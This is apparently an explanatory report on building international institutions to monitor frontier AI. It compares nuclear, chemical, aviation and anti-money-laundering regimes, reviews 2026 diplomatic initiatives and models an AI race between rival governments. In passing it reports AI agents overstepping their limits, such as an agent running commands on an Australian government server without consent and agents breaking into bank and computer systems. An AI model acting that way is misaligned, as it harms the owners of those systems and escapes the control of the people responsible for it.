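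This inspection system was possible because material for a bomb is rare, hard to produce and radioactive, and inspectors can weigh it. Politics mattered at least as much, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither had to open its own weapons plants to inspectors. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers.

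The comparison with AI is weakest here, because an AI inspectorate would mainly have to examine companies in the United States and China, the two countries with the most power to refuse. The IAEA's history shows that great powers will support inspections of other countries, which is a much smaller concession than opening their own companies to inspectors.

The IAEA also depends on others for enforcement. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where a permanent member may protect the accused. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

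### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons inspectors have more experience with private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declare factories that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of them. A company may cover a control panel or keep inspectors out of part of a building to protect a trade secret, but its government must then offer another way to show that nothing illegal is happening there.

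A member can also demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. In almost 30 years, no country has used this power. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, which is a good argument for the automatic triggers in the proposal from Uppsala University.

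Several things made the convention possible. Many armies no longer thought chemical weapons were worth keeping, the Cold War was ending, and governments held practice inspections to find out what would work. Large chemical companies helped design the rules. They wanted to protect their reputations and their trade, since the convention restricts sales of some chemicals to countries outside it. Even so, negotiations began in 1980 and the convention didn't take effect until 1997, 17 years later.

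The 1972 convention banning biological weapons, by contrast, has no inspectors. In 1995 negotiators began work on an inspection protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the country's biodefence work and the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies.

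Those objections had some merit. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a few cells and clean up within hours. But the draft had protections for companies, so commercial secrecy alone doesn't explain the failure. Secrecy concerns carried more weight because many officials doubted that the inspections would achieve much. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the 2023 paper that proposed the AI Safety Project, cites both conventions as evidence that negotiating verification is always difficult and often fails.

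AI resembles chemical weapons in some ways and biological weapons in others. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is at least as hard to hide as a chemical plant, and only a few companies own one. The finished weights are more like a microbe, because anyone with a copy can make more. Inspections are therefore more likely to control how companies train new models than to control models that have already spread.

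Trade secrets are a harder problem in AI than in chemistry. Inspectors can test a sample for nerve agent without learning how a company makes its pesticides. To find out what a training run is for, they may have to examine the code an AI company most wants to keep secret. Unless engineers can make something like the neutral data centre work, AI companies will have a stronger case against inspections than the drug companies did in 2001.

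### Auditing governments instead of companies

Civil aviation avoids some of these conflicts because international auditors check governments, which check the airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, checks whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a proper system for licensing pilots and airlines. It publishes scores and warns other countries about serious problems.

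The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but countries can refuse to let one land. After ICAO issued a warning about Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

This works because almost every country wants its aircraft to fly abroad. A crash is also hard to conceal, so governments soon learn if their rules have failed. Even so, ICAO, founded in 1947, did not begin compulsory safety audits until 1999. The United States had started checking foreign regulators in 1992, and many governments preferred a common audit to a separate one from each important market. The EU's rules for AI models could similarly build support for a common audit if other large markets began to demand different tests and reports from the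 same developers.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, also reviews governments. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 without a treaty. Experts from several member countries examine another country's laws, then visit it to interview officials and bankers. They judge both what the law requires and whether it has any effect, for example whether prosecutors bring cases. All the members then discuss the experts' report and can change it.

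If the gaps are serious, the FATF puts the country on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan with it to fix them. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which includes North Korea and Iran. Foreign banks examine payments from listed countries more closely or refuse them, so the whole economy suffers. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the standards, although the FATF has only about 40 members.

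The reviews have weaknesses that would matter for AI. A government can pass laws to please the reviewers and then hardly use them. The system is also much harder on weak countries than on strong ones. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list, although reviewers found serious gaps in American rules on who owns companies. Banks could hardly avoid doing business with the United States even if it were listed, and customers of American AI companies would be in a similar position.

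### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, adapt these models to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would work like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for supervising the most capable AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has suitable laws and a regulator that applies them.
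3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling them AI chips.
4. To keep its own certificate, a country may have to enforce these bans.

The fourth step addresses a common reason sanctions fail, which is that each country wants the others to bear the cost while it goes on trading. A country that kept buying the banned products would lose its certificate and its own access to the other markets, so governments could ignore the bans only by acting together.

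The design also protects trade secrets better than an IAEA for AI would, because the national regulator deals with the company and the international auditors examine the regulator. A Chinese official on an audit team might study how American inspectors work without seeing OpenAI's code. Countries that can't afford their own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

The first members matter so much because each country that joins makes staying outside more expensive for the rest. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $20 billion a year in profits abroad, and meeting the standards would cost them $3 billion. If certified countries provide 10% of those profits, staying outside costs $2 billion, and the country has little reason to join. If they provide more than 15%, it does better by joining. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a small group could start if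 a wider agreement proves too difficult.

The biggest problem is the United States, which has no federal law requiring companies to report AI incidents and so would probably fail a strict test. Certified countries would then have to ban products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, along with many goods that other companies had made using those products. Hardly any government would do that to its own economy, and it would be much easier to lower the standard until the United States passed.

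Customs officers would also struggle to detect where AI was used in a supply chain. An engineer might use an uncertified model to design one part of a car, and nothing about the finished car would reveal it. Bans on chatbots and other AI services would be easier to enforce because regulators can see who provides them, though this would not help with models that anyone can download.

Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI because, they argue, companies build most frontier systems and military agreements will take longer. That was a sensible place to start in 2023, but a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry, where the certifiers would have no authority.

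Some of the groundwork for certification exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on factors including whether their accreditation bodies have joined international agreements to accept each other's certificates, and whether their market-entry rules cover foreign AI services. An auditor could check both in a few days. Judging whether a national regulator would notice a dangerous model is much harder and would require the kind of technical staff most regulators lack.

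### Other kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes three other types of institution besides the joint laboratory. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both this paper and the certification proposal, so the two unsurprisingly fit together well.

The first is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Since 2023 governments have created two similar bodies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. Ho and his colleagues warned that AI would be harder to assess than the climate because the technology was changing quickly and there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. They thought smaller, less formal panels might be needed. The UN panel's short brief on the Hugging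 Face attack is closer to that idea than a large annual report is.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. The certification body that Trager and colleagues propose lies somewhere in between. Because billions of people already use AI, any such organisation would have to limit itself to a small number of advanced systems. But models that count as advanced may be widely available a year later.

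The third type, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build AI for countries that companies serve badly. Ho and his colleagues compare it to Gavi, which pools money from governments and private donors to buy vaccines for poorer countries. Countries could earn membership by accepting safety rules, a bargain much like the one Eisenhower offered in 1953. WAICO looks more like a collaborative than a regulator, but its published priorities don't make help depend on safety rules.

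Eisenhower's bargain also shows the danger of such an offer. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI model is even easier to repurpose than a reactor. The Collaborative could keep its models on its own servers and withdraw access from a country that misused them, though members might then feel they were only borrowing the technology.

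*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that one organisation could grow into most of these roles. It would begin as a forum for governments to discuss AI policy and later gain the power to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. According to the paper, states will probably resist handing over authority at first, especially where national security is involved. Starting small makes it easier to get governments to join, but stronger powers can take a long time to follow. The IAEA waited 40 years for wider inspection powers, and got them only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had shown that it needed them.

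### Who could do what

The next table shows what the five candidates do now or have the power to do:

| Function | Network of institutes | EU AI Office | OECD | UN system | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Partly, through members' research | Partly, with outside experts | Partly | Yes | Not yet |
| Fund safety research | Only through members | Partly, through EU programmes | No | Very little | Joint research promised |
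| Set standards | Guidance on testing | Yes, for the EU market | Voluntary principles and a questionnaire | Voluntary technical standards | Not yet |
| Exchange incident reports | No formal system | Receives reports, but shares few outside the EU | Collects news reports | No | No |
| Inspect | No, though some members test models | Yes, for models on the EU market | No | No | No |
| Enforce | No | Yes, on the EU market | No | Only if the Security Council agrees | No |

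The EU AI Office comes closest to performing all the functions, but only for the EU market. Worldwide, the largest gaps are in inspection, enforcement and the exchange of incident reports, which are the functions that depend most on the United States and China.

Connecting these bodies would be quicker than replacing them. The UN panel could keep assessing the science, and the network could turn its testing guidance into standards for regulators to adopt. The OECD would be a reasonable place for peer reviews of national AI regulators, because it already hosts the FATF's secretariat and runs similar reviews of how countries deal with bribery. Governments that control large markets would still handle enforcement. China belongs to neither the network nor the OECD, so Chinese developers would still need separate arrangements, either with Washington or through WAICO.

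Splitting the work would create new problems. If the network found a dangerous ability in a model, it would need to be free to share its evidence for the EU to act quickly. Companies might also get similar demands from several bodies and use the differences between those demands to delay. A single agency would avoid these problems, but governments would first have to agree on its powers, its budget and who would run it.

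### How long it takes

Governments have often founded an organisation within a few years and then taken decades to give it real power.

| Institution | Starting point | First working version | Time taken | Stronger powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Proposal, December 1953 | Agency founded, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Wider inspections, 1997 |
| Civil aviation | Convention signed, December 1944 | ICAO founded, April 1947 | 2 years 4 months | Compulsory audits, 1999 |
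| FATF | Founded, July 1989 | First standards, April 1990 | 9 months | First blacklist, 2000 |
| Chemical weapons | Negotiations, 1980 | Convention in force, April 1997 | 17 years | Included from the start |
| Biological weapons protocol | Negotiations, 1995 | None | Collapsed after 6 years | None |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 4 years 4 months | Enforcement, August 2026 |
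| WAICO | Proposal, July 2025 | Agreement signed, July 2026, but not yet fully operational | 1 year to signing | None announced |

AI models change much faster than this. In the British institute's tests, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete has been doubling every five months. If that continued, the tasks would become about three and a half times as long in the nine months the FATF needed to write its first standards, and nearly 400 times as long in the time it took to found the IAEA. The trend may not last, but negotiators who took as long as the IAEA's founders would probably finish with rules for models that hardly anyone still used.

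The FATF was quick because a few governments started without a treaty, wrote standards for themselves and let others join later. Trager and colleagues hoped for a similar approach, in which governments would hold a summit and agree within six months on how the new organisation would work, while the standards could come later.

Some types of rule also go out of date faster than others. A limit on training compute needs regular changes as algorithms improve. A rule that a company must warn the victim within 24 hours when its agent breaks into a computer system would make as much sense in 2030 as in 2026. A new body could therefore begin with rules about incidents and add the more technical limits once it had the staff to maintain them.

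International shipping law lets governments update technical rules without a new treaty each time. Under the main convention on safety at sea, an amendment normally takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object, and that date can be as little as 18 months after governments adopt the text. That would still be slow for AI, because the hacking tasks AI can complete could become about 12 times as long in that time. An AI agreement would need a technical committee that could lower a limit within weeks, with governments free to overrule it afterwards.

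## Whether governments would agree

A committee could lower a training limit within weeks only if governments gave it that power. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, have shown no sign of doing so. Many other countries want more control over AI, but so far they have signed only non-binding statements.

### The American case

The Trump administration objects to new international institutions for AI, regardless of their rules. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official set out this position before a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

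Some governments may refuse because they worry about slowing innovation. At the Paris summit in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could paralyse AI. If AI can help cure diseases, slowing it down means more people will die from them. Rules written for today's models may also be a poor fit for the next ones.

Another obstacle is sovereignty. American voters couldn't remove a UN committee for handling AI badly, as they can a president, and governments that censor their own citizens would help choose its members.

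The administration also treats winning the AI race against China as a national security priority. From that point of view, an agreement might restrain only the United States. American companies face courts, journalists and employees who leak, while the Chinese government could order a secret project and punish anyone who revealed it.

The worry about cheating is a good reason to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, which for now includes any limit on what data centres compute, but it is a weaker reason to refuse research into better checks. The administration is also willing to deal with China directly, since it proposed the incident channel. It persuaded American companies to sign the White House Accord, and its Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting that produced the Paris Call. The administration seems to accept arrangements that it controls or can easily leave.

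The White House has also tightened its control over who sees American models. According to the Armenian site Mitk, it told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. This may explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from the British institute in September.

### The Chinese case

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and it calls for sharing AI technology on open-source terms. It opposes forming "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

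Chinese officials have grounds for these complaints. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the network of AI safety institutes began without China. A safety standard written by the countries that deny China chips could look like another attempt to hold it back. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, every country has one vote, and China has good relations with many developing countries.

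Open models also appeal to governments that can't build their own. In June, Anthropic's foreign customers discovered that they could lose access to its models because of a decision in Washington. A country running a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't face that risk.

China's interests match its principles. Its developers are some months behind the American leaders, and giving models away helps them win users. But open models are much harder to monitor. In the initiative, China also insists on respect for national sovereignty, so it is unclear whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China was not among the original signers of the September call for controls on frontier AI, although the call suggests a new institution built on existing UN mechanisms. China's support for a UN role may not extend to a body with real power over Chinese developers.

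### Countries that depend on other people's AI

Most countries will never host a frontier AI developer, but their hospitals and banks will use AI or be harmed by AI accidents. Sovereignty matters to their governments too. OpenAI's agent, for example, ran commands on an Australian government server without any Australian's agreement.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often get no say in rules that affect them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency.

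Poor countries are also badly equipped to deal with attacks. HeadTopics, citing the World Development Report 2026, reports that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Yet many of their governments fear missing out on AI as much as they fear accidents. They are unlikely to support an agreement that slows AI down without helping them use it.

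These countries don't form a bloc. Kenya and South Africa signed both the September call and the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Britain wants to lead on AI safety but often follows the United States. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the 2025 Paris summit's declaration, and Mitk reports that Andy Burnham's government fears signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who works on AI at the UN, worried that France, Canada and the EU might push Britain out of the leading role.

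### Two calls, a request and a proposal

Four initiatives from the autumn of 2026 show how far these governments have got:

| Initiative | Who is behind it | Legal force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders at first; later 32 states and the European Commission | None | The powers, budget and thresholds of any new institution |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six national leaders and four companies at first; later 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | None | A timetable and penalties |
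| Bridgetown request, 23 November | The UN secretary-general and Barbados | None | Commitments from Washington or Beijing, and money |
| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Britain | None | An agreed text and signatures |

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September call, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signers came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France, the United States and China did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026).

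The signers want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But that agency's members accept inspectors, whereas a government could keep a promise to explore an institution by attending a few meetings.

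The Paris Call is more specific. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised that developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build ways to interrupt them. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

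The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. This could be the most useful promise, because the institutes' recent joint tests did not show which model got which score. However, the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could oversee models in different ways.

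The list of supporters has grown since the signing. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX. Attending the meeting did not mean signing, so the American Treasury secretary's presence is weak evidence of American support.

At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that need it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. He told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity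 for Global Cooperation*, that it was meant to make national approaches more compatible without imposing a single model.

This modest aim makes the request easier for governments to accept, but they don't have to. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI skills, but the summit declaration named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

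Burnham's Manchester Compact is the furthest from being agreed. He wants G20 leaders to agree to it on 27–28 November 2027. Reports agree on three of his four principles, which are human control, openness and independent scrutiny, but differ on the fourth. WSOC-TV lists keeping AI away from "bad actors", while IBTimes UK lists making sure that AI benefits the public. Burnham's team was still working on the principles the weekend before he presented them to Parliament, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. A member of his own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

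### Why rivals may race towards a danger they both fear

Guterres warned in Bridgetown of a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A simple game shows how such a race can happen even if both sides want to avoid it.

Suppose two governments have agreed to restrain their AI developers, and this restraint is worth C to each. A government that breaks the agreement alone wins the race, which is worth W, unless its haste causes a catastrophe that costs it L. If the probability of catastrophe is p, breaking the agreement pays when

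(1 − p)W − pL > C

or, rearranged,

p < (W − C) / (W + L)

With W = 10, C = 6 and L = 90, the threshold is 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. If officials put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, breaking the agreement is worth 7 to them, more than the 6 they get by keeping it. At 10%, breaking it is worth 0, so they do better to keep it.

That calculation assumes that the other government shows restraint. To see what happens if it doesn't, suppose that two racers are equally likely to win, that the loser gets nothing, and that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one or both of them race:

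| What happens | Value to you if p = 3% | Value to you if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| You race and your rival holds back | 7 | 0 |
| Both race | 2.15 | −4.5 |
| You hold back and your rival races | −2.7 | −9 |

At 3%, you do better by racing, whatever your rival does. The same is true for your rival, so you both race and each end up with 2.15 instead of 6.

At 10%, neither government wants to be the first to break the agreement. But if its rival is racing anyway, a government gets −4.5 from joining in and −9 from holding back, because it faces the same danger with no chance of winning. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the government thinks there is at least a 43% chance that its rival will too. If it also counts its rival's victory as a loss of 5, the figure rises to 53%. So two governments that fear each other's dominance can end up racing even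 if both believe the race is far too dangerous.

Monitoring gives each side a reason for confidence, and it can also deter cheating when the risk looks small. Suppose p is 3% and, when monitors catch cheating, they do so early enough for the other side to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds about 21%. An agreement may therefore work without perfect verification, as long as it provides early warning.

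In this game, safety research that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3% would make two racing governments better off, but it would tempt two that were holding back to race. Better safety methods could therefore make monitoring more important.

Nobody knows the real values, and officials in Washington and Beijing may disagree about them. If American officials believe the risk is 1%, surveys in which AI researchers put it at 10% will affect their decision only if they find those surveys convincing. Racing may also increase the risk. If a second country would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15% by joining the race, joining would be slightly worse than holding back. Evidence that could persuade both governments of the danger would therefore be very valuable, and this is a good reason to have scientific reviews that both help to produce.

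### Who would gain power from monitoring

Some critics would oppose an agreement even if governments could reach one, partly because they fear that monitoring would protect the largest companies. If complying with the rules costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $40 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. The largest developers keep calling for more oversight, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes, but this does not reassure the critics.

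Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the expensive duties only to large companies, as California does, and by paying for small developers' evaluations. Open models are harder to accommodate. A strict rule that a developer must be able to shut down its models would in effect ban publishing weights, since nobody can recall them once they are published. Mistral AI has published the weights of many of its models and still signed the Paris Call, so it must understand its promise more narrowly.

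Some kinds of monitoring raise more serious worries about surveillance than others. A report that an agent broke into a server need not contain anything about ordinary users, but monitors checking how people use a model may have to read users' messages, including questions about their health or politics. METR's evaluators at Anthropic do useful work without customer data, so governments could start with that kind of monitoring and demand a much stronger justification for anything more.

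Mottley's emergency switch could also be abused. Barbados might use it to stop a runaway AI agent, but another government might use it to cut off AI services just before an election, as some already do with the internet. Requiring a court's approval within a day or two would help prevent this in countries with independent courts. Elsewhere, a safer version would let a government switch off only the AI in its own offices and public services.

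The broadest objection is that an international body could concentrate power over AI. In reply, Guterres pointed out in Bridgetown that power is already moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Doing nothing therefore also concentrates power, but this doesn't prove that an international body would use its power well. The danger depends on what the body controls. An office that passes on incident reports has little power to abuse, while a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would have an enormous amount. Governments could start with the weaker powers and make any stronger ones expire unless members renew them.

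The German group AlgorithmWatch objects for a different reason. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He thinks a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking. In his view, prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

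Spielkamp is right about the delay, and governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate. But hacking laws usually require intent, which is difficult to prove when an AI agent broke in without being told to. The EU's AI Act also does little about models that a company uses only internally. Tougher enforcement would make companies more careful, but it wouldn't reassure the American and Chinese governments about what each other's developers were doing.

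### What a coalition without Washington or Beijing could do

British officials speak of a "coalition of the willing". According to Enikos.gr, some in the government want to proceed in two steps. Countries would first agree on technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and they expect the United States, China or both to resist it. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a strong agreement there.

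Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown achieved in 2009, when Britain last led the G20 and the group's leaders created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the world's banks. Conditions were much more favourable then, because the crisis had already ruined American banks and Washington wanted other countries to act. But the board still exists, and the United States and China are both members. Stan reports that its chair called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability. Governments could ask the board to collect reports of AI attacks on banks without creating the kind of new institution that Washington opposes.

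In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued for the more forceful step of requiring companies to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they could sell in the signatories' markets. This would extend the European Union's approach to more markets.

But carrying out the threat would be expensive for the countries making it. Suppose AI developers earn $6 billion a year in profit from the coalition's markets, and businesses there gain $40 billion a year from using the models. If the conditions cost the developers $8 billion a year, they would do better to leave, and the coalition's businesses would lose their $40 billion. Its governments would probably back down first. The coalition should therefore set conditions that are cheap to meet and easy to check, such as warning any victim within 24 hours. Companies could also agree to general principles cheaply, but they could do so and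 change very little.

Some conditions could also leave companies unable to obey both the coalition and the White House. For example, the coalition might demand early access to a model that the White House had told its developer not to share. Conditions about incident reports and published test results are less likely to cause such a conflict.

The coalition has one other source of leverage. The Netherlands, an original signer of both calls, is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. In theory, the Dutch government could let ASML sell them only to chipmakers whose customers accept monitoring. This would put the country's most valuable company at risk, and The National reports that a proposal to restrict China's access to chips is already meeting opposition there. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light source, an essential part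 of its machines, in San Diego.

None of this would let the coalition see an unreleased model inside an American or Chinese company, or stop the two countries from racing. The coalition could still help its members protect themselves, for example by sharing incident response teams with countries that have none. It could also develop the tools that the American and Chinese governments would need if they changed their minds.

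Smaller countries have done this before. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect secret nuclear tests with a worldwide network of seismic stations. Negotiators used this work when they wrote the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.
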